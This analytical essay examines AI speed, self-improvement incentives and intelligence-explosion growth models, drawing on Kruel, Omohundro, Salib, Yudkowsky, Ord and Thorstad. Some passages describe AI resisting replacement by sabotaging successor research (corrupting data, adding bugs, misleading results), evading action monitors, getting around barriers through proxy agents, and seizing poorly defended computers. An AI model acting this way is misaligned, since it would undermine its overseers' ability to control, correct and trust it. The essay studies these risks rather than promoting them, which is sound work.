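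The batching described above favours slower systems on shared hardware. The engineer who proposed a million-fold speed-up in the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* doesn't expect anyone to build it, because he argues that slower systems sharing hardware produce far more economic value from the same silicon and electricity. He also thought greater serial speed was useless at the time because models went badly wrong within minutes, an objection that is much weaker now that agents can work for hours or days. His third argument, that a robot's arm can't move a million times faster just because its controller thinks that much faster, has held up better.

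A faster agent also helps little when its work has to wait for a person. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 40 minutes on the long computer tasks mentioned earlier. If a reviewer looks at the result four hours later, running the agent 2.5 times as fast saves 24 of the 280 minutes, less than 9%. Some software teams already produce code faster than they can review it, so a faster agent mostly lengthens their review queue. The practitioners who were content with agents that take five minutes were probably in a similar position.

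Companies offer discounts for slower responses and charge more for faster ones, which suggests that there is demand for both. But list prices don't show how many tokens people buy at each speed.

### Hanson's economy of many speeds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson considers a case in which the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, up to what he calls the "top cheap speed." Within that limit, an hour of the emulation's subjective time costs about the same whether it runs at human speed or a hundred times faster, so an employer can choose whatever speed suits the job. Above the top cheap speed, the cost rises faster than the speed.

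Emulations in Hanson's model therefore run at many speeds. He guesses that a typical one runs about a thousand times as fast as a person, while retired ones run slowly to save money. Emulations with physical bodies run at speeds that suit those bodies, and smaller bodies can move faster. If a body ten times smaller needs a mind ten times faster, a mind a thousand times as fast as a person's would suit a body less than two millimetres tall. Hanson also expects emulations to cluster at a few standard speeds, because those running at very different speeds would find it hard to talk to each other.

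His assumption that speed can vary without changing quality applies well to language models. Fast mode runs the same model and gives answers of the same quality, just as an emulation keeps its abilities when its owner speeds it up. Speed also varies with the job, as it would among emulations, from fast voice assistants to slow overnight batches.

In Hanson's model, the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, but the price of a language model rises faster than that. At list prices, an hour of output from Claude Opus 5 costs about $4.75 at standard speed and $24 in fast mode, so the buyer pays about five times as much for 2.5 times as much text. Slowing a language model down saves money only until the batch of users sharing a chip is large enough to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

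A paused emulation takes up storage for a whole brain, whereas a paused conversation with a language model needs storage only for its text, because all conversations share one set of weights. An owner can keep millions of conversations paused at little cost. Providers also have their own reason to offer only a few standard speeds. All the users in a batch advance together, one pass at a time, so providers benefit from grouping buyers who want the same pace.

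### The boundary between generality and speed

Erdil's analysis traces the fastest speed available at each price. A similar boundary might exist between generality and speed. Programs that do a single task extremely fast, such as calculators, would be at one end, and systems that can attempt almost anything but take longer would be at the other. A developer on the boundary could make a system more general only by making it slower, unless someone found an improvement that moved the boundary.

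Some researchers argue that sudden jumps in available AI are unlikely because developers compete to make AI as useful as possible, and usefulness depends on both generality and speed. If a slow but very general system were possible, someone would already be selling it for jobs where its speed was good enough. The first fast and general system would then replace one that was only a little slower or a little narrower. On this view, weaker AI will have changed the world a great deal before the most powerful kind arrives.

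A product can get much faster by moving along such a boundary, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, even if the boundary itself hardly moves. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI raised the model's top speed to about 2.5 times the standard rate, and two weeks later it previewed a service that ran at up to 14 times the standard rate, a more than fivefold increase for customers who got access. The service used existing chips, on which smaller models had already been running at several hundred tokens a second.

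One objection is that developers may be solving some crucial part of the problem with a fundamentally inefficient type of algorithm. A better type could make the work a hundred times faster overnight, on chips that already exist. Defenders of gradual change reply that they know of no economically important case like this, and that one would shift their view. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, seems to be one. The version that James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965 needs about a hundred times fewer operations than the direct method for a signal of 1,024 samples, and it quickly became a standard tool. (Earlier mathematicians had found versions of it, but few people who needed it knew.)

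Such jumps are probably rare in problems that many people have worked on for years, because the methods are already close to the best possible. Jumps are more common in neglected problems, so the objection is strongest if general intelligence depends on something few researchers are working on.

Another objection is that chimpanzees have brains not very different from ours but no science or industry. If a small change in brains made such a large difference, a small step in generality might do the same for AI. The reply is that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so they were far from the boundary for that ability, whereas AI developers do select for useful work. This reply is persuasive for abilities that developers can measure and sell. It is weaker for abilities that are useless until several parts work together, because nobody earns money from the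 intermediate steps.

The argument also covers only AI that people can buy or use. A laboratory that kept its best system secret could be well ahead of the public boundary, and its first release would look like a jump to everyone else. Gradual change can also be fast. Even the quickest crossing estimated earlier from slower than a person to faster would involve no sudden step.

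## Whether most designs would improve themselves

A company can sell a fast, general system for years without it ever helping anyone build a better one. Kruel's 2011 argument is about this possibility.

Kruel agrees with people who worry about AI that a system won't care about humans unless somebody makes it care. He argues that, for the same reason, it won't care about taking over the universe as fast as possible unless somebody makes it care about that too. He therefore expected his pi-computing AI, and most others with simple goals, to "just bob up and down".

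Engineers normally limit how long a job may take, how far it extends and what it may use up. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* applies this to a stock example, an AI that consumes the world to make paperclips. Its makers would have to be skilled enough to build something that could take over the universe, yet forget to limit the time, space or energy it uses. Kruel finds this combination unlikely. He expects harmless outcomes to be more common because any advanced system comes with many such limits.

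The weaker part of the argument is the claim that a system indifferent to power would not act to get it. A system that doesn't want power for its own sake may still seek it as a means, just as a person who doesn't care about money needs some to travel. The limits are more persuasive, but they help only if they hold, and one commenter on the post asks what would happen if the AI changed some of its own parameters.

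### When an improvement is worth its cost

Kruel adds that self-improvement may not be worth the resources it takes. He compares intelligence to a searchlight for discoveries nobody knows are there. A brighter light reaches further, but the remaining discoveries may also lie further apart, and each gain in intelligence may make the next one require more computation. A rational system might then do better to pursue its goal with the intelligence it has, or to put its resources into something else, such as better sensors.

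The system would also need hardware, which takes a whole economy to produce. Kruel points out that it would have to get this hardware with the abilities it had before improving. A commenter replies that, with a convincing business plan, it might get a lot of hardware on credit and repay the loan once it had become more capable.

A single improvement is easy to analyse. Suppose a system will work on a task for a time *T*, and can first spend a time *C* making itself faster by a fraction *g*. The improvement pays if

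(1 + *g*) × (*T* − *C*) > *T*, which means *T* > *C* × (1 + *g*)/*g*

If a system can make itself 10% faster with a week of work, doing so saves time only if its task would otherwise take more than 11 weeks. It should therefore spend the week improving itself before a ten-year assignment, but not before an afternoon's work.

The size of the job matters as well as its length. Another commenter imagines a program that needs a kilowatt to run and makes a machine 5% more efficient. The program saves more power than it uses only in machines rated above 20 kilowatts, so it would be well worth running in a power station but not in a robot vacuum cleaner, which uses a few watts. Kruel is right that a rational system might decline to improve itself, but whether it should depends heavily on how much work it has left to do.

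### What Omohundro assumes about goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro reached nearly the opposite conclusion three years before Kruel. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) lists self-improvement among the "drives" of advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system works. If the system is powerful enough, those actions can include changing its own software and hardware. Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns to learn faster, it will play better chess "forever", so it has a strong reason to make the change.

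This is a good answer to Kruel's point about indifference, but it depends on the word "forever". Omohundro also counts the benefit over the system's "entire future" in the 2008 paper. This makes *T* infinite in the formula above, so every lasting improvement is worth making, no matter how small it is or how long it takes. But a robot that has to win one game by six o'clock has no reason to spend a month redesigning itself.

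Omohundro also appeals to a theorem from economics that others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some *utility function*, a score for how desirable each outcome is. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up anywhere better. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove such flaws.

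But the theorem doesn't determine which utility function the agent has. A function that rewards winning today's game and ignores everything after it satisfies the theorem. A fully rational system can therefore be as short-sighted as its makers choose, and the claim that almost all goals give a reason for self-improvement is true only if almost all goals extend far into the future.

His doubts about restraining such systems do not settle the matter either. He expects an intelligent system to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. If its makers kept it away from its own code, or made it averse to changing that code, it might build other agents to run the improved version. This is plausible for a system that already has a reason to improve. But a time limit inside the goal removes that reason, so the system has no barrier to work around.

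But an AI with a limited goal may still put unlimited effort into it. Suppose an AI has to clean the dust from exactly one room. If it maximises its chance of success, it can always raise that chance slightly by checking again. In an example that goes back to Bostrom, such a system could use up a large share of the world's resources checking for the last speck. So Kruel's designers would have to limit the time and resources that go into the job, as well as the job itself.

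They would also have to set those limits fairly low. The improvement that takes a week and adds 10% is worthwhile for any deadline longer than 11 weeks. If each whole number of weeks from 1 to 1,000 is counted once as a deadline, 989 of the 1,000 limited goals, or almost 99%, still favour the improvement. If the deadlines were all a few hours, none would. The share of goals that favour self-improvement depends on the choice of measure, just as the share of slow programs does.

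Some goals discourage self-improvement even without a deadline. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives as examples using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. Both are strange goals for a machine, and developers have little reason to choose the second. A preference for using few resources is more realistic, because whoever pays for the electricity also wants the machine to use less.

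### Whether an AI should fear its successor

Omohundro warns that self-modification is dangerous for the system that attempts it. A change that subtly altered its goals might make it behave badly, by its current standards, for the rest of its existence. He expects systems to study themselves closely before they change anything.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, goes further and argues that most systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. He applies the usual case for fearing advanced AI to an AI deciding whether to improve itself. Humans have reason to fear a more capable system because it may have different goals, because it will find resources and self-preservation useful for almost any goal, and because nobody knows how to make it share human goals (the *alignment problem*). An AI that could build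 a more capable successor would face the same danger. Salib writes of what AIs want and fear, but says readers can take these words as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system acts.

Salib gives several reasons why an AI that copies its own goal into its successor might not avoid the problem. Suppose training rewards an AI for each paperclip it makes. If the successor has a copy of the same rule, it earns reward for its own paperclips and competes with its maker for steel.

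The maker could connect both systems to a single shared reward, but a system doesn't always learn to pursue what its training rewards. An AI that learned to make paperclips by bending wire might come to value bending. Its successor might find that casting works better and come to value casting. The factory would then produce more paperclips, but the successor would be a failure by the first AI's standards, because the first AI valued bending wire rather than the paperclips themselves.

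Salib cites an experiment that produced this kind of mismatch. Researchers trained an AI in a virtual world where it collected keys and used them to open chests, and they rewarded it only for opening chests. Keys were always scarcer than chests during training. When the researchers moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key, including the useless ones. An AI also can't simply copy the goals it has actually learned, because they are spread across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

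What a system would do then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor. In three of the six possible orders, it can align its successors before it recognises the danger, so it improves itself to the limit without pausing. In the other three, it recognises the danger first, and either stops improving itself or doesn't start until it has solved alignment.

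Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognise that advanced AI is dangerous first, then learn to improve itself, and solve alignment last. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, but only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

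One reply is that improvements don't have to be so drastic. People take medication for concentration and practise new skills without much fear of becoming someone else. A program could move to a faster processor, add a calculator or train narrow helper programs. It could make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task. It could also go slowly, checking its goals after each change and keeping a backup.

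Salib replies that such changes are less likely to transform what a system can do. He also doubts that backups would help, because a version whose goals had changed would not want to go back. He thinks even the changes that look safest carry some risk. If a system values bending metal itself, a copy of it would be a competitor, and a mind running at very high speed would face such different circumstances that its priorities might shift.

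Small changes can add up, though, and so can their risks. Fifty improvements of 5% each compound to about an 11.5-fold gain. If each independently had a one in a thousand chance of disturbing the system's goals, the chance of at least one disturbance would be about 5%. These invented figures show why a system might accept a series of small steps after rejecting a single large one. Salib's argument applies best to retraining, and less well to hardware, tools and other changes that leave the learned goals alone.

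Salib's argument also assumes that AIs would act on the danger once they recognised it. Many people recognise it and build more capable AI anyway, partly because their rivals would do so if they stopped. Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than humans, since there may be few of them at first and they might be able to show one another their code. But an AI whose owner plans to replace it within months has less to lose by building a successor, especially if it could influence what the successor values.

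Kruel's argument applies to systems with narrow limits, which have little to gain from improving themselves, while Salib's applies to systems with lasting goals, which have more to lose if a successor doesn't share them. If both arguments are even partly right, fairly few systems might set out to improve themselves without prompting.

### Improvement at the developer's request

A system's own goals may matter much less than its owner's. An agent that works on a task for an hour has no reason to spend a week improving itself, but the company that owns it expects to run such tasks for years, so the improvement is well worth paying for. The company could assign an agent as indifferent to self-improvement as Kruel's pi machine to test training methods for the next model, and the agent would do it because it was the assigned task, just as the pi machine computes digits.

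Salib doesn't count such cases as self-improvement. In a footnote, he says that people might use narrow AI tools, which have no awareness of their own goals, to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger. He leaves it out because he is answering an argument about systems that pursue their own goals. But AI development would go just as fast whether the idea of improving AI came from a person or from an AI.

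Developers already use AI to develop AI on a large scale. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes Anthropic as one of several companies focusing on AI that can improve itself with little or no human help. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans.

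Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, the level called "leads", a person describes the task in general terms and oversees the work, but the AI can do most of it. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. (Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.) In more than 90% of the work, AI either led or collaborated closely with people. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, at which a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use by itself.

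The 26% is best treated as a rough figure. Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages, which may leave out much of what people worked out in their heads or in conversation. It also used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work. If the models consistently overrate such work, 26% is too high, but that would not easily explain the rise since February.

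The index also measures who does the work, not how much sooner the next model arrives. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. But AI has clearly become better at some of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly mastered the test.

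Claude did not need to want a successor to do any of this, since engineers assigned the tasks. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The same models also draft letters and plan holidays for customers, which does nothing to make the next model arrive sooner. Whether a mind is non-accelerating therefore depends partly on its job, so it is hard to say what share of designs are non-accelerating.

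A system's aims could matter again if it resisted being replaced. Salib suggests that AIs might try to prevent humans from building their replacements by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. Anthropic screens its agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked more than 20,000, or about one decision in 47,000. A blocked action isn't necessarily sabotage, and a capable saboteur would try to avoid being blocked, so this figure is weak evidence either way. But the agents are cooperative enough that Anthropic relies on them for a large part of its research.

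### From a small share to a small risk

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Kruel is right about the share, and only a small fraction of designs would speed up the making of better AI. The risk would still depend on how many designs people try. If each design has a probability *p* of being an accelerating one, and the designs are independent, then the chance of at least one among *N* designs is

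1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

For a hundred designs and a *p* of 1%, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at 69 designs and 99% at 459. (Kruel also mentions 1%, but he is discussing the probability of an intelligence explosion, not the share of designs that could cause one.)

| Share of accelerating designs | 10 designs | 100 designs | 1,000 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
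| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A small share therefore implies a small risk only if the number of independent designs is small compared with 1/*p*. But real designs are far from independent, because developers copy one another's methods and adapt their own earlier models. If the hundred designs are variants of only five, and all the variants of a design behave alike, there are five independent draws and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

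The expected number of accelerating designs is one, whether there are a hundred independent designs or five families of twenty similar ones. Among the independent designs, usually none, one or two will accelerate. Among the families, usually none will, but if any design does, at least twenty will. Similarity makes acceleration less likely to happen at all but harder to contain if it does, since many developers would have such a system at about the same time.

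Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose each of the five families has a 10% chance of being promising, and each variant in a promising family has a 10% chance of being an accelerating design. Each variant still has a 1% chance overall. A family produces at least one accelerating design with probability

0.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 8.8%

and the chance for all five together is about 37%. So the same 1% share can give a chance of 5%, 37% or 63%, depending only on how similar the designs are. This is the chance that such a design appears at all, and the chance of a disaster could be much lower.

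### Developers search for useful designs

The calculation still treats developers as if they chose designs at random. Almost none of the strings in Yudkowsky's trillion-bit space is a working chess program, yet such programs are widely available because people set out to write them. Another commenter on Kruel's post says that people want machines to do things fast and will build them that way, so it hardly matters what machines would do if nobody told them to act quickly. AI developers likewise select for ability by testing models and keeping the ones that do well.

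Even an imperfect test changes the share considerably. Suppose that 1% of candidate designs would be useful for AI research, and that a test passes 90% of the useful ones and 5% of the others. The useful designs then make up

0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15%

of those that pass. If the survivors take another test that is just as accurate and makes independent mistakes, the share rises to 77%. Developers also do more than filter candidates. They change a promising design and test it again, and once a method works, their competitors adopt it.

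Selection can also reduce the share of a given kind of design. One commenter thinks designs prone to take over the universe are common among all possible minds, but doubts they are as common among those humans would think to program. Most customers want a system that finishes the job and stops, and developers can reject one that tries to acquire resources it doesn't need. If a test caught 90% of such systems and rejected few of the others, a 1% share would fall to roughly 0.1%. The test would catch only behaviour that appears during it, so a system that behaves well until it has more power would pass.

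These two kinds of selection are compatible, because a laboratory can favour agents that are good at AI research and also stay within their limits. An agent that works for four hours, uses only the computers it has permission to use and takes no interest in its own future fits Kruel's description of a harmless design. When it stops, the laboratory can give its results to the next agent.

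## Whether self-improvement tends to die out or run away

When each agent's results help build a better agent, the gains may shrink each round until progress barely accelerates, or grow until progress becomes extremely fast. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that progress is far more likely to reach one of these extremes than to end up anywhere in between.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting interest. A person who owns a bond and keeps the interest in a drawer gains the same amount every year, while a person who buys more bonds with the interest gains more each year. People have improved their technology with brains that hardly changed, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms changes the thing that does the improving. He expected this process either to die out, because its improvements lead to no further ones, or to "go FOOM", his term for an extremely rapid rise. Growth at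 a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He called this narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI was unlikely to fall within it.

*Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a wiki page that collects his statements on the subject, includes a comment in which he wrote that, from a human perspective, an AI will be "so slow as to be bottlenecked, or so fast as to be FOOM". He compared the human pace to the temperatures at which people can live, which are rare in a universe that is mostly far colder or hotter.

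Yudkowsky had also written that nobody could predict the course of such a rise quantitatively, because real progress is full of jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls. One commenter replied that he then couldn't call the middle outcome unlikely, or say that the rise might take a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that an astronomer who doesn't know exactly where an asteroid will go can still estimate how small a region it must pass through to hit the Earth. This is fair, but the astronomer also needs a rough idea of how widely the possible paths spread. Nobody has a good equivalent for self-improvement, which would be a measure over possible laws of returns.

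The same commenter pointed out that humans will do all the work of improving an AI at first, perhaps for many years, and that the AI will depend on the human economy for parts even after that. Another commenter thought there was no keyhole, because reinvested interest can grow exponentially at any rate, and no particular rate separates slow growth from fast.

### A growth equation

Many models of self-improvement use a single equation, which makes these objections easier to judge:

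dA/dt = kAʳ

Here *A* is the capability of AI, and the left-hand side is how fast it rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The *returns exponent*, *r*, determines how much present capability speeds up further progress. When capability doubles, progress becomes 1.7 times as fast if *r* is 0.8, twice as fast if *r* is 1, and 2.3 times as fast if *r* is 1.2.

Dividing both sides by Aʳ and integrating from a starting capability of 1 gives

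(A^(1−r) − 1) ÷ (1 − r) = kt

and so, for any *r* other than 1,

A = (1 + (1 − r)kt)^(1/(1−r))

When *r* is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential e^(kt).

Suppose *k* is 1 a year. With *r* = 0.8, capability after five years is (1 + 0.2 × 5)⁵, or 32 times its starting value. With *r* = 1, it is e⁵, or about 148 times. With *r* = 1.2, capability after *t* years is 1/(1 − 0.2*t*)⁵ times its starting value, which passes every finite value as *t* approaches five.

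| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 13 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 98 |
| 4 | 9 | 19 | 55 | 165 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12 | 32 | 148 | 1,024 | No finite value |

Yudkowsky is right that small differences in *r* eventually matter enormously, and that only one exact value gives steady exponential growth. But progress doesn't stop when *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.8, the growth rate falls from 100% a year to 50% over the five years, and capability keeps rising without limit. The range of values that gives neither a flat line nor an overnight explosion isn't very narrow, since any *r* between about 0.4 and 1.1 gives between a tenfold and a thousandfold rise in five years.

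The pace also depends on *k* as much as on *r*. With *r* = 0.8 and a *k* of 10 a year, capability rises 32-fold in six months and about 160,000-fold in five years. With *r* = 1.2 and a *k* of 0.02 a year, the asymptote is 250 years away, and capability rises by only 11% in the first five. Most people would say the first system had raced ahead and the second had stalled, even though the first has the lower exponent.

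If *A* is 1 today, *k* is today's growth rate, which still depends heavily on human researchers. Training algorithms improve roughly threefold a year, as mentioned earlier, which would make *k* about 1.1 a year, close to the value in the table. Growth would start at roughly that pace for any value of *r*, unless handing research over to AI raised *k* abruptly.

An AI may still spend very little time near the human level. Yudkowsky wrote that AI was roughly as good as the best human Go players for one week in late January. The overlap can be this brief at any value of *r*, provided the AI's growth rate is high when it reaches the human level.

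### Where the returns exponent comes from

A standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, makes it possible to break *r* into parts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of researchers, technology has the exponent 1 − β, which is below 1, so its growth rate falls. Economists call such models *semi-endogenous*, because lasting exponential growth in technology requires growth in the research workforce as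 well.

The workforce can grow along with the technology if AI does research as well as people do. Let *A* now be the efficiency with which AI programs use computing power. The amount of digital labour is then the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by that efficiency, so *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a constant amount of computing power, this is the growth equation again, with *k* = δC^λ and

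r = 1 + λ − β

A doubling of efficiency doubles the digital workforce, which makes research 2^λ times as productive. The doubling also uses up ideas, which cuts the proportional gain from a given amount of research by a factor of 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. For example, *r* is 1.2 when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and 0.8 when the two values are swapped.

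The formula for *k* helps explain one of Yudkowsky's examples from 2008. He imagined an AI that improves itself so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents others, and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. If λ is 0.25, *k* rises tenfold, and the changes take five years instead of fifty. The AI's self-improvement seems to have gone from stalling to running away, although *r* hasn't changed.

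In this model, *A* measures only efficiency, so progress adds digital workers without making them smarter. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and suggests treating it as a lower bound because the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if digital workers can replace people at every stage of research.

### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

In the growth equation, any *r* above 1 leads to an asymptote. Ord investigates whether this is true of all growth that is faster than exponential, by replacing kAʳ with an arbitrary positive function, f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting capability, A₀, to infinity:

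∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Capability has a vertical asymptote exactly when this total is finite, which Ord calls the *blow-up condition*. If f(A) = A² and capability starts at 1, the total is one year. If f(A) = A, the total is infinite, so capability grows exponentially forever without reaching an asymptote.

The function f(A) = A ln A lies between these two. It makes capability grow faster than any exponential, but capability never becomes infinite. Starting from 2, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 5 × 10⁴⁴ after five. Ord thinks research could follow such a law if each researcher became slightly more productive as the community grew. But he considers the range of functions that behave this way narrow, and any duplication of work or shortage of easy ideas could push growth out of it.

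Growth of this kind looks much more likely once the model takes account of how long an improvement takes.

### Generation time

In the equation, every gain contributes to the next one immediately. In practice, an AI has to finish an improvement, and developers may have to train a new model, before anyone benefits. The *generation time* is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Ord's examples range from seconds for a change to the software around a model, to months for a better way of training, to decades for a new kind of chipmaking machine.

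Suppose each generation takes a year and adds *A*² to a capability of *A*. Starting from 1, capability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. In the continuous version of this rule, capability approaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the stepwise version has only doubled. The stepwise version never reaches infinity, because any period contains a finite number of generations and each adds a finite amount. This holds however large the gains are, as long as the generation time can't fall below some minimum.

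An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so their lengths must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Ord proves that there is an asymptote exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. The gains don't have to grow, since adding 1 to capability in every generation is enough.

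One of his examples comes from Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist who imagined in 1985 that AIs would take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AIs then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on, so computers become infinitely fast after four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 in total. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. Computers are 64 times faster after four years and 262,144 times faster after five. Growth is still extraordinarily fast, but from the sixth doubling onwards it is ordinary exponential growth.

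Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. He describes a plausible course in which AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over the work and shortens the self-improvement loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until it levels off near some limit. The extent to which faster thinking can shorten the loop is a separate question, since training runs and factories take time too.

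Nuclear fission shows how much the speed of growth depends on generation time. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes the first artificial self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. At that factor a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. It was that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same factor on their own, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

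Yudkowsky uses the reaction to describe three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size. In an "intelligence combustion", it leads to slightly more than one, and in an "intelligence explosion", it quickly leads to many more. His case for combustion is that the world economy, full of clever people who reinvest their gains, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. He had already set such examples aside in 2008 because the brains behind that growth stayed the same.

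### Reasons to expect a slowdown

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that such growth is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence. In a model by Bostrom, for instance, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

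Even a model that fits past data well may not predict future growth. For much of the twentieth century, the world's population grew at least exponentially, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion. Ord accepts that growth towards an asymptote must stop somewhere, but argues that such a model can still be useful if it fits a large part of the rise.

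Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject, regardless of who studies it.

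But diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out an explosion. Whether one happens depends on how β compares with λ. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for 43 years, which makes 21.5 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is only 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of the number of transistors. If each doubling of transistors had in turn doubled the research effort, as in Solomonoff's example, the process would have run away despite the falling productivity. It would still have run away if each doubling of transistors had added only 15% to the effort.

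Thorstad also questions whether better computers add that much to research. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, in which exponential increases in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. A leading circuit had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks few people would believe.

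Yudkowsky gives an extreme example of how self-improvement could fizzle out. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back only the natural logarithm of that amount, 6.908 units. If it reinvests them, the total return rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add practically nothing.

Whether growth looks exponential or linear depends on the scale, though. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent. If a program's rating rises by the same amount every year, those odds improve exponentially. So the chess data alone can't show that intelligence grows slowly. Changing the scale also can't add or remove an asymptote if both scales run to infinity together, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

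Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks avoids this difficulty. If developers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time without limit, but not the remaining tenth, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Improving hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, and a delay in any of these may hold up the rest. Transistors are also approaching physical limits, since they are already only about ten times the width of an atom. These are good reasons to expect an explosion to end, but they don't show how far it would get first. Even a tenfold gain in efficiency, though small compared with the gains Thorstad argues against, could matter a great deal.

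Thorstad finds the arguments for an explosion weak. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems, and supports this by comparing Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that a single example from the early days of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had yet to be made, can't show that such returns will last. Bostrom's model assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, which makes *r* equal to 2. Bostrom bases this on Moore's law. He assumes that research effort stayed constant while the law held, but it rose 18-fold.

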